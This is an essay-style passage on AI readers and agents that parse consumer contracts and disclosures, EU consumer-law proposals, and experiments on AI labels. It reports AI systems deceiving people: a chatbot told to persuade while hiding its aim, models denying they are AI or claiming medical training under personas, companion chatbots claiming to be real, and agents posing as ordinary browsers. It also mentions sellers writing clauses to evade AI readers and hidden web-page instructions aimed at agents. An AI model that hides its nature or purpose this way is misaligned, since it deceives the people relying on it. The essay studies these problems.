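Many disclosure rules have failed because people have limited time and patience. Shoppers don't open software licenses, and borrowers at a closing can't get through a hundred pages of mortgage forms. A program can read both in seconds. If it can also pick out the few lines that matter to its user, then many of these rules may have been sound and failed only because people didn't read the disclosures.

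Two law professors, Arbel and Becher, made this argument in *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers* in 2022, some months before ChatGPT appeared. They called tools that read and assess contracts, disclosures and privacy policies "smart readers". They showed that language models could already put a contract in simpler language, adapt the presentation to the reader's background, explain what a term means, and rank the contract against others. For someone insuring a phone, that might mean a one-paragraph summary, an answer to whether the policy covers a phone dropped in the bath, and a warning that most rival policies have a lower deductible.

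On the evidence so far, simplification is the least promising of the four. The simplest privacy policy that Ben-Shahar and Chilton tested had little or no effect on what people understood or did, and somebody still has to read an AI's summary and care about it. Ranking looks better because it gives the buyer a verdict. Someone who learns that a policy is the second worst of twelve doesn't need to understand the clause that put it there. Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that people want advice and have little use for data, and a smart reader gives them advice when it ranks contracts.

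AI readers also weaken the argument that each new disclosure makes the others less effective, because a program can read a fifty-first mortgage form with almost no extra computation. Lawmakers could therefore add a disclosure that only software will read, without reducing the effect of the rest. This does not help with banners and labels that people still read themselves.

An accurate AI reader could take over noticing, reading and understanding, three of the seven steps in the disclosure chain. Arbel and Becher, in *How Smart are Smart Readers*, found that language models shortened contracts by 66.9% without losing much essential information. An AI that can also buy things could take over the next step, acting on the disclosure. The remaining three steps would still depend on lawmakers asking for the right facts, and on companies stating them truthfully and finding it profitable to change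 their conduct.

### More detail, written for machines

Christoph Busch, a professor of European business law at the University of Osnabrück, expects consumers to delegate more of their everyday purchases to AI agents, which would search for products, compare them and sign the contracts. His paper *AI Agents as Enablers of Personalized Law* proposes "agentic disclosures". Sellers would have to publish more information than they do now, in a structured form designed for software, and each buyer's agent would pick out what matters to its user.

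AI readers reverse the usual advice to keep disclosures short. Busch agrees that more detail would be counterproductive for human readers, but a hotel could publish 300 facts about its rooms if an AI agent will read them. An agent working for a wheelchair user would report only the width of the bathroom door, while one working for a parent would report only whether the hotel has cots.

Legal scholars had already proposed tailoring disclosures to each person, but they expected sellers or regulators to do it. A seller can tailor a disclosure only if it knows a good deal about the customer, and it may use that knowledge to raise the price. Under Busch's proposal, every agent gets the same full disclosure and selects what matters to its buyer. This also eases one difficulty that Ben-Shahar and Schneider see for lawmakers, who have to guess which few facts will suit millions of different people.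 Lawmakers could instead require a long list and let the agents choose.

Busch opposes reducing what sellers have to disclose when an agent is buying. An agent can search reviews, comparison sites, expert reports and the news, so it may seem to need less help from the law than a person would. Busch objects that less disclosure would shift risk to consumers, because whether someone made an informed purchase would depend on how good her agent was, and most people can't judge that. He expects the result to be unequal and opaque, and hard to hold anyone accountable for.

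Mandated disclosure can also give AI agents facts that never reach review sites because only the seller has them, such as how long it will supply security updates for a camera or to whom it sells customer data. And when a seller makes a false statement that the law required, a regulator has a clear case against it, whereas it is much less clear whom to blame when an agent draws a wrong conclusion from forty customer reviews.

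The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers that drafts model laws, reached a similar position. Under its principles for digital assistants in consumer contracts, a seller's duty to give information before a sale still applies when an assistant makes the purchase. Sellers therefore can't use the assistant as an excuse to withhold information. The principles leave open what happens if a seller meets this duty by sending the assistant every required fact, but the assistant passes none of them on to the consumer.

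Busch's proposal also has a drawback that he does not discuss in the essay. Longer disclosures contain more statements to check, and regulators have struggled to check even food labels. Agents could help by comparing a seller's claims with complaints and test results, but they can't weigh a product or open it up.

### What European law offers an AI reader

Parts of EU law already require information in a form that software can read. The Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms and other internet services, requires these services to provide important information about their terms in an "easily accessible and machine-readable format". A more ambitious example is the digital product passport, a file of structured data about a single product that buyers can open with a QR code, for example. It lists materials, manufacturing methods, environmental features and options for repair and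 recycling. The EU is making the passport mandatory in stages, by product category, between 2026 and 2030.

Few people will read a product passport before buying a washing machine. But an AI agent could compare the passports of forty machines and list those that an independent shop can repair. The passport suits this job because an outsider can check many of its entries against the machine. An entry such as "contains recycled steel" is harder to verify, and would be no more reliable than any other unaudited claim.

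Busch (2026) proposed going further in *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection*, published in July by CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple, Temu and TikTok. Busch recommends "compliance by protocol". A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that two computer systems exchange. Companies would build the duties to inform, obtain consent and provide redress into the protocols that agents use to buy things. For example, the format for an offer might have compulsory fields for the total price, the seller's identity and the right to cancel, and the purchase would fail if any were empty.

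Busch thinks this would make compliance "largely self-enforcing". That seems right for missing information, and it would have helped with New York City's missing bias audits. It would not help with false information, because a protocol can check that the price field contains a number but not that the seller will charge that amount. Companies would probably write the protocols, as they usually do, so they would decide which fields exist.

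Busch also points to rules that don't fit agents. EU law requires consumers to acknowledge explicitly that placing an order obliges them to pay, which is why checkout buttons state this. Nobody has settled whether an agent can give that acknowledgement for its user. Many other duties assume a person looking at a screen, and Busch argues that a company cannot comply with them when two systems trade directly. Existing law also gives little guidance on who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

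Until recently, lawmakers paid little attention to these questions. CERRE's *The Digital Fairness Act and the Future of EU Consumer Law* called shopping by agents "the blind spot" in the political debate over Europe's next consumer law. The European Commission's proposal for that law, the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), was published on 11 November 2026 and covers agents. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which has differing national versions, with a regulation that applies directly in all 27 member states.

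The act is still a proposal, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, have yet to take positions on it. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the act would apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The post describes that as a short time for a law that would require companies across the consumer internet to redesign their websites and apps.

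Articles 26 and 27 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act cover systems that make contracts for consumers. According to the Czech trade journalist Dolejš, in *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, companies offering such systems would have to give users clear controls. On first use, each user would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some (for example, those above a certain price) or none, and could change that choice at any time. Whenever the system asks for approval, it would first have to show basic information, including the price and the seller's identity. The definition of these systems may also cover simple shopping tools that follow fixed rules and use no AI.

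The agent's provider owes these duties to its user, whereas agentic disclosures would go from the seller to the agent. These duties also rely on a human reader again. A user who confirms every contract will see a price and a seller's name each time, and after some weeks will probably approve most requests at a glance. A user who chooses to confirm nothing won't be asked to review anything before the agent buys, so she is protected from a bad contract term only if the agent can find it and acts on it.

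Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, criticizes the proposed Digital Fairness Act for leaving people to protect themselves against practices that companies design and test. The criticism is about addictive features, which companies would mainly have to let users turn off, and the essay leaves the rules on agents for separate analysis. But the settings for agents are open to a similar objection, because they most help users who think carefully about them. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, leave open whether the proposal protects consumers well when AI agents are involved.

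### How many readers it takes to remove a bad term

A person whose AI reader warns her about a contract can protect herself by walking away. The larger hope is that enough people will walk away to make the seller improve the contract for everyone. Ben-Shahar (2008), in *The Myth of the “Opportunity to Read” in Contract Law*, observed that unread contracts create opportunities for the companies that draft them. The standard economic reply is that a large enough minority of careful buyers can remove those opportunities, because a seller that can't tell careful buyers from careless ones has to offer them all the same terms.

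Suppose a company sells subscriptions to a chatbot and earns a margin *m* on each sale. A clause in its terms lets it sell customers' conversation records, which brings in a further gain *g* per customer. A share *a* of buyers reads the clause and goes elsewhere. Without the clause, the company earns *m* from every buyer. With it, the company earns *m* + *g*, but only from the 1 − *a* who stay. Dropping the clause is therefore more profitable when

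*m* > (1 − *a*)(*m* + *g*), which is the same as *a* > *g* / (*m* + *g*).

If the company's margin is $20 per buyer and the clause adds $2, the threshold is 2/22, or about 9.1%. With 1,000 potential buyers, the company makes $20,000 without the clause. If 90 buyers leave over the clause, the other 910 bring in $20,020, so the company earns more by keeping it. If 91 leave, the total is $19,998, and the company earns more by dropping it.

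Human readership is far below that number. Two shoppers in a thousand open a software license. Even if all of them read it and left, the company would still profit from any clause worth more than about 4 cents per customer.

The sum depends on several assumptions, and some of them are generous to the theory:

- Every buyer is worth the same to the company and sees the same price and terms.
- Buyers who object can find a rival with better terms, and they don't come back.
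- The company knows how many buyers it is losing over the clause.
- The price stays the same if the clause goes. In practice the company might raise it to recover some of the $2, and some buyers would rather have the cheaper subscription with the clause.
- The clause harms the person who reads it. As with consumer labels, this mechanism would put hardly any pressure on developers over catastrophic risk.

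AI readers raise *a* by increasing the number of people who are, in effect, reading. Let *s* be the share of buyers who delegate reading to an AI, *d* the probability that the AI detects the clause, and *h* the probability that the buyer or the agent then acts on the warning by going elsewhere. The share who leave is

*a* = *s* × *d* × *h*.

Suppose that 30% of buyers have an AI read the contract, the AI detects the clause 80% of the time, and half of the warnings lead the buyer to leave. Then *a* is 12%, which is above the threshold, so the seller removes the clause. The 70% of buyers who didn't use an AI reader also get the better contract. If only 30% of warnings lead the buyer to leave, *a* is 7.2%, which is below the threshold, and the seller keeps the clause for everyone.

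The table shows these and other cases for 1,000 buyers. The figures for AI readers are illustrative, not measured, and they leave out the one or two buyers who might still read for themselves.

| Case | Buyers who leave over the clause | Profit with the clause | Profit without it | Does the clause survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers only | 2 | $21,956 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Base case: 30% delegate, 80% detection, 50% act | 120 | $19,360 | $20,000 | No |
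| Base case, but 30% act on the warning | 72 | $20,416 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Base case, but 20% delegate | 80 | $20,240 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Base case, but 60% detection | 90 | $20,020 | $20,000 | Yes |
| Base case, plus false alarms on 20% of clean contracts | 120 | $19,360 | $19,400 | No, but only just |
| The same false alarms, and 40% act on the warning | 96 | $19,888 | $19,520 | Yes |

The "yes" and "no" answers leave out some of the benefit because they concern only a clause worth $2. When 7.2% of buyers leave, the company still keeps that clause, but it loses money on any clause worth less than about $1.55. With human readers alone, that threshold was 4 cents. So even a modest number of AI readers could eliminate many small abuses. The most profitable clauses would be the last to go, since any clause worth more than about $2.73 survives even when 12% of buyers leave. Buyers may well react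 more strongly to those clauses, which would help remove them, provided the clauses also cost buyers a lot.

Whether a company drops a bad clause depends as much on its profit margin as on what the clause earns. A company that makes only $2 on each sale, and another $2 from the clause, would keep it until half of its buyers left. AI readers would therefore put the least pressure on businesses that sell cheaply and make their money from the small print, which are the businesses where reading it matters most.

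Because *s*, *d* and *h* are multiplied together, a low value for one can offset high values for the others. Busch reports estimates that AI agents could handle 10% to 20% of online purchases by 2030. At 20%, with the other figures unchanged, only 8% of buyers would leave and the clause would stay. About 23% of buyers would have to delegate for the clause to be dropped. The estimates count only purchases that an agent makes, so people who just ask a chatbot to look over a contract would add to the share who delegate.

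The difference between asking a chatbot and sending an agent matters most for *h*. Arbel and Becher's smart reader informs a person, who may have spent twenty minutes choosing a subscription and not want to start again. One of the reader's four abilities, ranking, makes it easier to choose another seller, but the person still has to choose. An agent that compares ten sellers before its user has chosen one can leave out those with the clause. If an agent always did this, *h* would be 100% and only about 11% of buyers would need to delegate. This is a strong reason to prefer Busch's version of the argument to the earlier one, provided that agents can get into the shops and are loyal to the people they buy for.

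### False alarms and clauses written to escape detection

An AI reader will sometimes warn about a contract that has nothing wrong with it. Suppose this happens with 20% of clean contracts. In the base case, the company would then lose 30 of its 1,000 buyers even after dropping the clause, so its gain from dropping it falls from $640 to $40. In general, if false alarms drive away a share *b* of buyers from a clean contract, the threshold for *a* rises from *g* / (*m* + *g*) to (*g* + *bm*) / (*m* + *g*). With these numbers it rises from 9.1% to 11.8%, just under the 12% of buyers who leave over the clause.

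False alarms probably do more harm by teaching people to ignore warnings. In the last row of the table, users act on 40% of warnings instead of 50%, and the clause easily survives. Without the false alarms, acting on 40% of warnings would have been enough to remove the clause, because 9.6% of buyers would have left.

Success could make this problem worse. Imagine 100 sellers, half of them using the bad clause. An AI reader that detects 80% of bad clauses and wrongly flags 20% of the other contracts issues 40 correct warnings and 10 false ones, so users are usually right to heed them. Now suppose AI readers work so well that only 10 sellers still use the clause. The same reader issues 8 correct warnings and 18 false ones. With more than two-thirds of the warnings wrong, a sensible user would start to dismiss them, and the clause would become profitable again. The market might settle at a middle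 level, where bad clauses are rare enough that people ignore some warnings but common enough that the warnings are still useful. A more accurate reader would make bad clauses rarer but not eliminate them.

Sellers can also try to lower *d*. Arbel and Becher warn that smart readers rely on black-box models, whose inner workings users can't inspect, and that sophisticated parties can exploit them. A company's lawyers could test twenty versions of a clause on the most popular AI readers and use the one that triggers the fewest warnings. If that cut detection from 80% to 60%, the seller would come out $20 ahead by keeping the clause. Careful human readers have different blind spots, so a lawyer can't write around all of them at once, but if most buyers rely on the same two or three models, the lawyer only has to get past those.

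The European Law Institute's model rules would forbid businesses from designing online interfaces in ways likely to impair a digital assistant's ability to do its job. That seems to cover hidden instructions in a web page meant to mislead an agent. It is less clear whether it covers an honest, legally precise clause that is hard for current models to recognise, and a court would have trouble telling such a clause from ordinary legal drafting.

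Arbel and Becher also worry that smart readers might lead judges and policymakers to relax their guard too soon. Elvy (2022), reviewing their article in *Novel Language Models as a Technological Solution to the No-Reading Problem*, notes that such technology may affect the core justifications for protecting consumers. Courts sometimes refuse to enforce a harsh term partly because nobody could expect an ordinary buyer to have read it. Once anyone can ask an AI to read a contract, a company will argue that the buyer had every chance to know about the term.

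If judges accept that argument, bad clauses become more valuable to companies, which can count on enforcing them. Suppose this doubles the gain from the clause to $4. The share of buyers who must leave to make the clause unprofitable rises to 16.7%, above the 12% who leave in the base case, so the company puts the clause back. A judge who relaxed the rules because AI readers were protecting people would have undone that protection. Buyers without an AI reader would suffer the most, since they would lose both the court's help and the protection they got from other buyers' AI readers.

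### When sellers can tell who is reading

The informed minority protects other buyers only if sellers cannot tell the two groups apart. That was a safe assumption with human readers, because sellers could not tell which visitors to a website would read the terms closely. Agents are easier to identify because some announce themselves when they connect, although Staufer and colleagues found others that made their traffic look like a person's. Compliance by protocol would let sellers identify agents automatically, because purchases by agents would arrive through a separate channel.

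A company that recognises AI agents can offer them a contract without the clause and keep the clause in the contract that people see. In the base case, the 300 buyers who delegate to agents now have nothing to object to, and they bring in $6,000. The other 700 accept the clause unread and bring in $15,400. The total is $21,400, compared with $20,000 if the company left the clause out for everyone and $19,360 if it included the clause for everyone. The company does not need to deceive anybody, since each customer gets the contract shown at the checkout.

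The 700 buyers without an agent are worse off than if the company could not tell which buyers had one. They are probably also the people least able to look after themselves, since people who are short of money or uneasy with technology may be slow to let an AI shop for them. Busch uses inequality as an argument against lighter disclosure duties, but the same concern applies to his own proposal if sellers can publish one set of terms for machines and another for people.

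Separate contracts do help people who delegate, however, even when few buyers do so. A company that can treat agents separately compares its gain from the clause with its losses among agents alone. In the base case, 40% of them would leave, far above the 9.1% threshold, so the company earns more by offering them a contract without the clause, even if they are only 1% of buyers. If only 30% of warnings lead anyone to leave, separate contracts give 300 people a better contract and make nobody worse off, because a single contract would have kept the clause for all 1,000.

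Lawmakers could respond by requiring sellers to offer the same terms to people and to agents, which a regulator could check by buying the same product both ways. By this arithmetic, the rule does good only once enough buyers delegate and act on warnings. Below that point, the early users would lose their clean contract and the others would gain nothing. Lawmakers would have to know roughly where a market stood before imposing the rule, and *a* probably differs a great deal between, say, plane tickets and chatbot subscriptions. If they already know which clause they object to, banning it would protect all 1,000 buyers, whether or not they have an AI to read for them.

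## What people do when told they are dealing with an AI

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument implies that people who notice an AI label will buy, confide and believe much as they would have without it. Researchers have run enough experiments to test this, at least for belief. The prediction holds up well for people chatting with a chatbot and less well for pictures in a social media feed, and it fails for notices that explain what the AI is trying to do.

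### A label against a statement of purpose

In the week before Article 50 took effect, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a nearly direct test of it on 1,500 UK adults. Each participant rated one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot, and rated the policy again. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign for the policy and instructed it to persuade the person with facts and evidence, without revealing that goal.

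Everyone got the same chatbot, and only the notice differed:

- The control group saw a plain chat window.
- The label group first saw a card with the EU's official "AI generated" badge and a sentence explaining that the conversation partner was a chatbot and not a person. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. A banner above and below the messages then repeated the point throughout the chat.
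- The purpose group saw the same card with more on it. It warned that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, quoted the instructions, and added that these forbade it to admit any of this during the chat.

The control group moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, the label group 13.1 points and the purpose group 6.3. After adjusting for starting positions, the researchers found a gap of 0.06 points between the label and control groups. They had decided in advance that an effect under 3.7 points in either direction would be too small to matter, and the data ruled out anything larger. This is stronger evidence than a study that merely fails to find an effect. The label also made no meaningful difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was.

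People did read this notice, unlike the software licenses, and 97.8% of the label group correctly recalled it afterwards. But the label gave them no new information, since 98% to 99% of people in every group, including the control group that saw no label, said they had been talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the control group remembered a label they had never seen. In terms of the seven steps, people noticed, read and understood the notice, but had no reason to do anything differently.

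Members of the purpose group argued back more in their heads, found the conversation more manipulative and rated the chatbot about five points colder, though they were not noticeably angrier. They also thought the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They wrote slightly more messages than the control group. The estimated effect of the notice was in the same direction on all 60 policies.

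Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that the experiment doesn't show which part of the longer notice produced the result. The line about concealment is surely the most alarming, and a company that had to publish it would probably delete the instruction first. An ordinary statement of purpose might therefore reduce the effect by less than half.

A notice may also become less effective as people see it more often. The study is limited by its use of one model, one style of argument, a British online panel, and policies on which an earlier study had found people easy to persuade.

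The warning might have a larger effect outside the experiment, because participants had to stay for at least two rounds, whereas someone who read it in real life could close the window. A company writes its own statement of purpose and can lie in it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such notices to be binding and open to audit.

Less persuasion also may not mean better judgment. The chatbot argued from facts and evidence, and someone who discounts sound evidence because a campaign supplied it ends up worse informed. The experiment measured how much people changed their views, but not whether those views became more accurate. A government that openly used a chatbot to explain a vaccination programme might lose as much persuasiveness as a lobbyist would.

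Warnings about political bias seem to have a similar effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people given such a warning found the chatbot less persuasive and were less willing to use one again to challenge their opinions.

### When it matters who is speaking

If the label failed only because everyone already knew, it should work on people who don't know. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to that with 1,601 Americans. Each read a short AI-written argument for one of four little-debated policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

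The messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average. Only 31% of people who saw no label thought an AI had written the text, so the AI label told most people something they would not have assumed. Of those who saw it, 94.6% believed it. Yet people who saw the AI label moved by almost the same amount as people who saw no label, a difference of 0.11 points. They moved about one point less than people who saw the human label, which could easily be chance. Gallegos and colleagues designed the study to detect a gap of three points, so a smaller real one may exist. Older participants did move less with the AI label than with the human one. The AI label also included the word "expert", which may have made it more flattering than any label a law would require.

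Results from live conversations are more mixed. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported belief they held. Some believed they were talking to an AI, and the researchers told others it was an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the AI and "expert" groups. In their comments, 45% of the "expert" group clearly took the chatbot for a human and 21% suspected an AI, but excluding those who were suspicious did not change the result.

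Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) got a different result on COVID-19 in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*. A chatbot that people knew to be an AI lowered their confidence in a conspiracy theory by about 7 points. The same chatbot lowered it by about 13 points when it was introduced as a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker. The researchers had predicted the reverse because they expected people to see a machine as more neutral, but participants saw the supposed human as more neutral.

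The researchers may have inflated that gap by excluding 87 people who doubted that they were talking to a human, since people who found the arguments weak may also have been quicker to doubt the speaker. The excluded people did start with similar beliefs, however. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people scrutinize the source more when their health is involved, or that opinions of chatbots have worsened since the earlier study. Either would explain the conflict, and telling them apart would require repeating both studies.

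If the COVID-19 result holds, an honest notice made people less willing to give up a false belief. That would show that a notice can change what people think and still leave them further from the truth, though it wouldn't justify pretending to be a journalist.

The effect of labels is clearest for pictures. In two experiments, *Labeling AI-generated media online* found that labels on social media posts with AI-generated images modestly but reliably reduced belief in the posts' claims, by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. The labels also made people slightly less likely to say they would share the posts.

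The difference between pictures and arguments makes sense. A photograph of a flooded street is evidence of a flood only if somebody took it there, so learning that a machine made the image removes the evidence, while the case for paying student athletes is as good or as bad whoever wrote it. A notice therefore seems to need to tell people something that they did not know and that bears on their decision. The label on the campaign chatbot told people nothing new, the label on the policy messages was mostly irrelevant to their decision, and the statement of purpose was both new and relevant.

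*Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) cites a large 2019 experiment by Luo and colleagues in which disclosing that the seller was an AI cut purchases by more than 79%. Customers in that experiment could not otherwise tell the AI from a human. A shopper who opens a chat window today probably assumes that a machine will answer, so the same notice should reduce purchases far less. The 2019 figure is a better guide to cases where people still expect a human.

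### Reminders in companion chatbots

Users of companion chatbots are the people least likely to learn anything from a notice that they are talking to an AI, since they chose an artificial companion. Yet lawmakers have mandated the most notices for these chatbots. According to Higley's *Ask the expert* (2026), New York's law requires companion platforms to tell users at least every three hours that the companion is a machine and "is unable to feel human emotion". California has a similar rule for minors.

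Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot may fail or do harm. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots know that the chatbot isn't human and become attached anyway. Many confide in it because a machine will not judge them or gossip. Confiding deepens attachment, so a reminder could increase the attachment it is meant to reduce. It could also make a lonely person feel lonelier. In the worst case, they fear, reminding a suicidal user that the companion cannot be reached in this world might encourage the user to attempt suicide to join it. One young person who died by suicide had written of wanting to join the chatbot.

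These claims are in some tension. If users already know the companion is an AI, a reminder should have no effect. To cause distress, it must make them dwell on something they know, as a remark about a dead husband can hurt a widow who hasn't forgotten that he died. But such a reminder might also help some users by breaking their absorption long enough for them to put the phone down. An experiment could show which effect is larger, but nobody seems to have published a randomised test of repeated reminders. The companies could easily run one by varying the timing and wording between users.

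The limited evidence gives little support to the reminders. *CompanionSim* (2026) notes that evaluations of boilerplate disclaimers often find limited effects in real use. Still, whether a reply comes from a human or an AI has some bearing on people seeking comfort. In a study described in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, all participants received AI-written replies, and they rated them as more empathetic when the label named a human author.

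Talking with a companion chatbot can also weaken the effect of a notice. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), one man explained that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he still felt she existed. Many participants reported that their companions had claimed to be "real". A platform could display New York's reminder on schedule while the chatbot contradicted it in the next message. A rule against such claims would prevent this.

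If lawmakers want to keep a periodic notice, it could state something users are less likely to know, such as how many hours they have spent talking to the AI that day and that week. Someone three hours into a conversation may have lost track of the time, and those totals would be relevant to deciding whether to stop. The notice would resemble the payday-loan envelope that added up the fees, but nobody has shown that this approach would work with AI conversations.

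### Whether an AI admits what it is

Utah's law and the European guidelines both rely partly on people asking whether they are dealing with an AI. In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested how six text models respond to that question. They asked it in 20 versions under 35 sets of background instructions, ten times each, for a total of 7,000 tests per model.

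When instructed to be a helpful assistant, most of the models admitted to being an AI almost every time they were asked. When the instructions gave the model a persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most of them. When the instructions also forbade the model to say it was an AI, every text model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Some gave evasive answers and others claimed to be human. Even with an added line telling the models always to disclose when asked, the rate stayed below 25% under the instructions that forbade it.

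The tests used single questions in English, and the exact rates are out of date because developers have since replaced several of the models. The pattern extends beyond invented friends. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) collected 19,200 responses from 16 open-weight models. Models that readily described themselves as AI under neutral instructions often stopped doing so when they played a professional. When asked how they had acquired their knowledge, some described medical school and surgical training.

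This is a worse failure than a missing banner, because a patient who asks that question has shown that the answer matters to her, and she gets a false answer. The company may not have intended this, since an instruction to act as an experienced doctor can be enough to cause it.

Gausen and colleagues want developers to train models to answer truthfully when asked whether they are an AI, regardless of their instructions, so that a business using the model can't switch the behavior off. This approach leaves role-play intact for people who want it and adds no new notices. But it protects only people who think to ask, and a parent who hears a cloned voice begging for ransom money probably won't. A determined fraudster can also choose a model that answers falsely or modify one to do so.

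### Agents that contact strangers

The user of an AI agent knows that it is an AI, but *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that a person who receives its email may not. A restaurant owner who answers its call may not know either. These people are the most likely to learn something from an identity notice.

People's guesses are a poor substitute for disclosure. *RealityTest* (2026) cites research in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants could not reliably tell AI-generated scam calls from recordings of people. They took breathing and hesitation as signs of a human, and mistook some flat-voiced people for machines. Whether a caller is a person or an AI can also affect what someone does, such as whether they read out a card number or trust a promise. These studies tested whether people could recognize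 AI, not how they would respond to a notice, so the case for a notice here rests more on reasoning than on trials.

People who disclose that they used AI in their work can lose the trust of others. *The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports thirteen experiments that measured this loss. According to Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor graded with AI, and clients' trust in a graphic designer fell by 20%. Softer wording, such as a note that a human had checked the output, did not prevent the loss, and neither did making disclosure mandatory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when people disclosed it themselves.

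Those last two findings explain why voluntary disclosure is unlikely to spread. Suppose that admitting AI use reduces a client's trust in a designer by 20% and that exposure would reduce it by 30% (the second figure is illustrative). The designer then keeps more trust on average by saying nothing, unless the chance of exposure is more than two in three. The experiments measured trust, not lost business, and the loss of trust may shrink as AI use becomes common. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026), a study of 40 news readers, concluded that not every disclosure reduces trust.

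Agents face a similar penalty on the web when they disclose that they are AI. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that about one site in five refuses an agent that declares itself as AI. Most of these refusals are not stated in any published policy, and most stop if the agent claims to be an ordinary browser. On most of the affected pages, the refusal changed what the agent told its user. A developer whose agent identifies itself therefore sells a worse product than a rival whose agent does not. This fits Staufer and colleagues' finding that only seven of 30 agents had stable, published identifiers that a website could verify.

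A disclosure mandate, if enforced, can remove the advantage of hiding that an agent is an AI, but it cannot make websites or strangers welcome the agents that comply.

### Disclosing how good the AI is

People who know they are dealing with an AI may still want to know how often it is right. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market to see what people do with that information. Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, judging whether a skin image showed cancer, whether to approve a loan and whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, they could decide themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. The researchers expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time.

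Some participants got no information about the systems. Others saw an accuracy score, which was low for two-thirds of the bad systems but misleadingly high for the other third, like a benchmark result that doesn't carry over to real use. The researchers also varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine).

Seeing the score did not change how often people used AI, but it helped them choose better systems. They got about 1.2 more answers right in every ten when the market had three bad systems, and about 0.8 more when it had six. With nine bad systems, the gain was too small to be reliable. Only one of the four high-scoring systems in that market was good, so the sensible choice was to use none of them, but many participants kept delegating.

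Another 30 people faced the market with nine bad systems but also saw a data quality score that let them identify the good one with certainty. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people with no information. Even so, they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions, and so got roughly five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a wish to stay in control and lingering distrust as possible reasons.

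These notices worked better than the AI label because they gave people a fact they lacked when they were choosing between alternatives. Conditions were more favorable to the notices than in a real market, since every score was truthful and the same test applied to every system. The most useful score, on the quality of the training data, is the hardest to get outside a laboratory because developers disclose little about their data.

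## What happened to earlier disclosures written for machines

The idea that software could read disclosures for people dates from the mid-1990s, when US officials were worried about online privacy and few people expected consumers to read a long policy at every website. Engineers proposed browsers that would read each site's policy, negotiate with the site and act for the user without interrupting her. People could then choose sites based on privacy, and perhaps accept a discount in exchange for their data. Busch now recommends something close to this, with AI agents in place of browsers.

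### P3P, the privacy policy for browsers

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, began formal work on the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P) in 1997 and published it in 2002. By then, the standard no longer included negotiation between machines. In *Necessary But Not Sufficient* (2013), Lorrie Cranor, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who had worked on P3P, attributes the removal to the feature's complexity, a lack of industry interest and concern that it would not benefit consumers.

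The part that remained let a site turn its privacy policy into multiple-choice answers. For each set of data, the site chose from 17 data categories, 12 purposes, six types of recipient and five retention rules. It saved the answers in a file at a standard place on its server, where any browser could fetch them.

A site could also send a much shorter summary, called the compact policy, with each cookie (a small file that lets a site recognise a returning browser). The summary was a string of three- and four-character codes. FIN meant that the site collected financial information, TEL that it used data for telemarketing, and IND that it might keep data indefinitely. An extra letter showed whether people had a choice, so TELo meant telemarketing unless the person opted out.

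Microsoft's Internet Explorer was the most important program that read these disclosures. From version 6, its default setting checked the codes on third-party cookies, such as those from an advertising network with a banner on another site's page. It rejected any that came without a compact policy, or whose codes indicated the use of identifiable information without a choice for the user. Users could pick a stricter or looser setting, but the vast majority kept the default. Cranor's informal polls suggested that almost nobody outside privacy circles had heard of P3P, so the browser was probably acting on disclosures that most of its users did not know existed.

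This gave companies a strong reason to publish. Advertising networks adopted P3P widely because they needed their cookies, and about a third of the most popular websites adopted it too. But Internet Explorer only looked for combinations of codes on a list of bad ones, and did not check that a policy was complete or that the codes were real. It accepted cookies from Amazon, which sent the single made-up code "AMZN", and from Facebook, which at one point sent "HONK".

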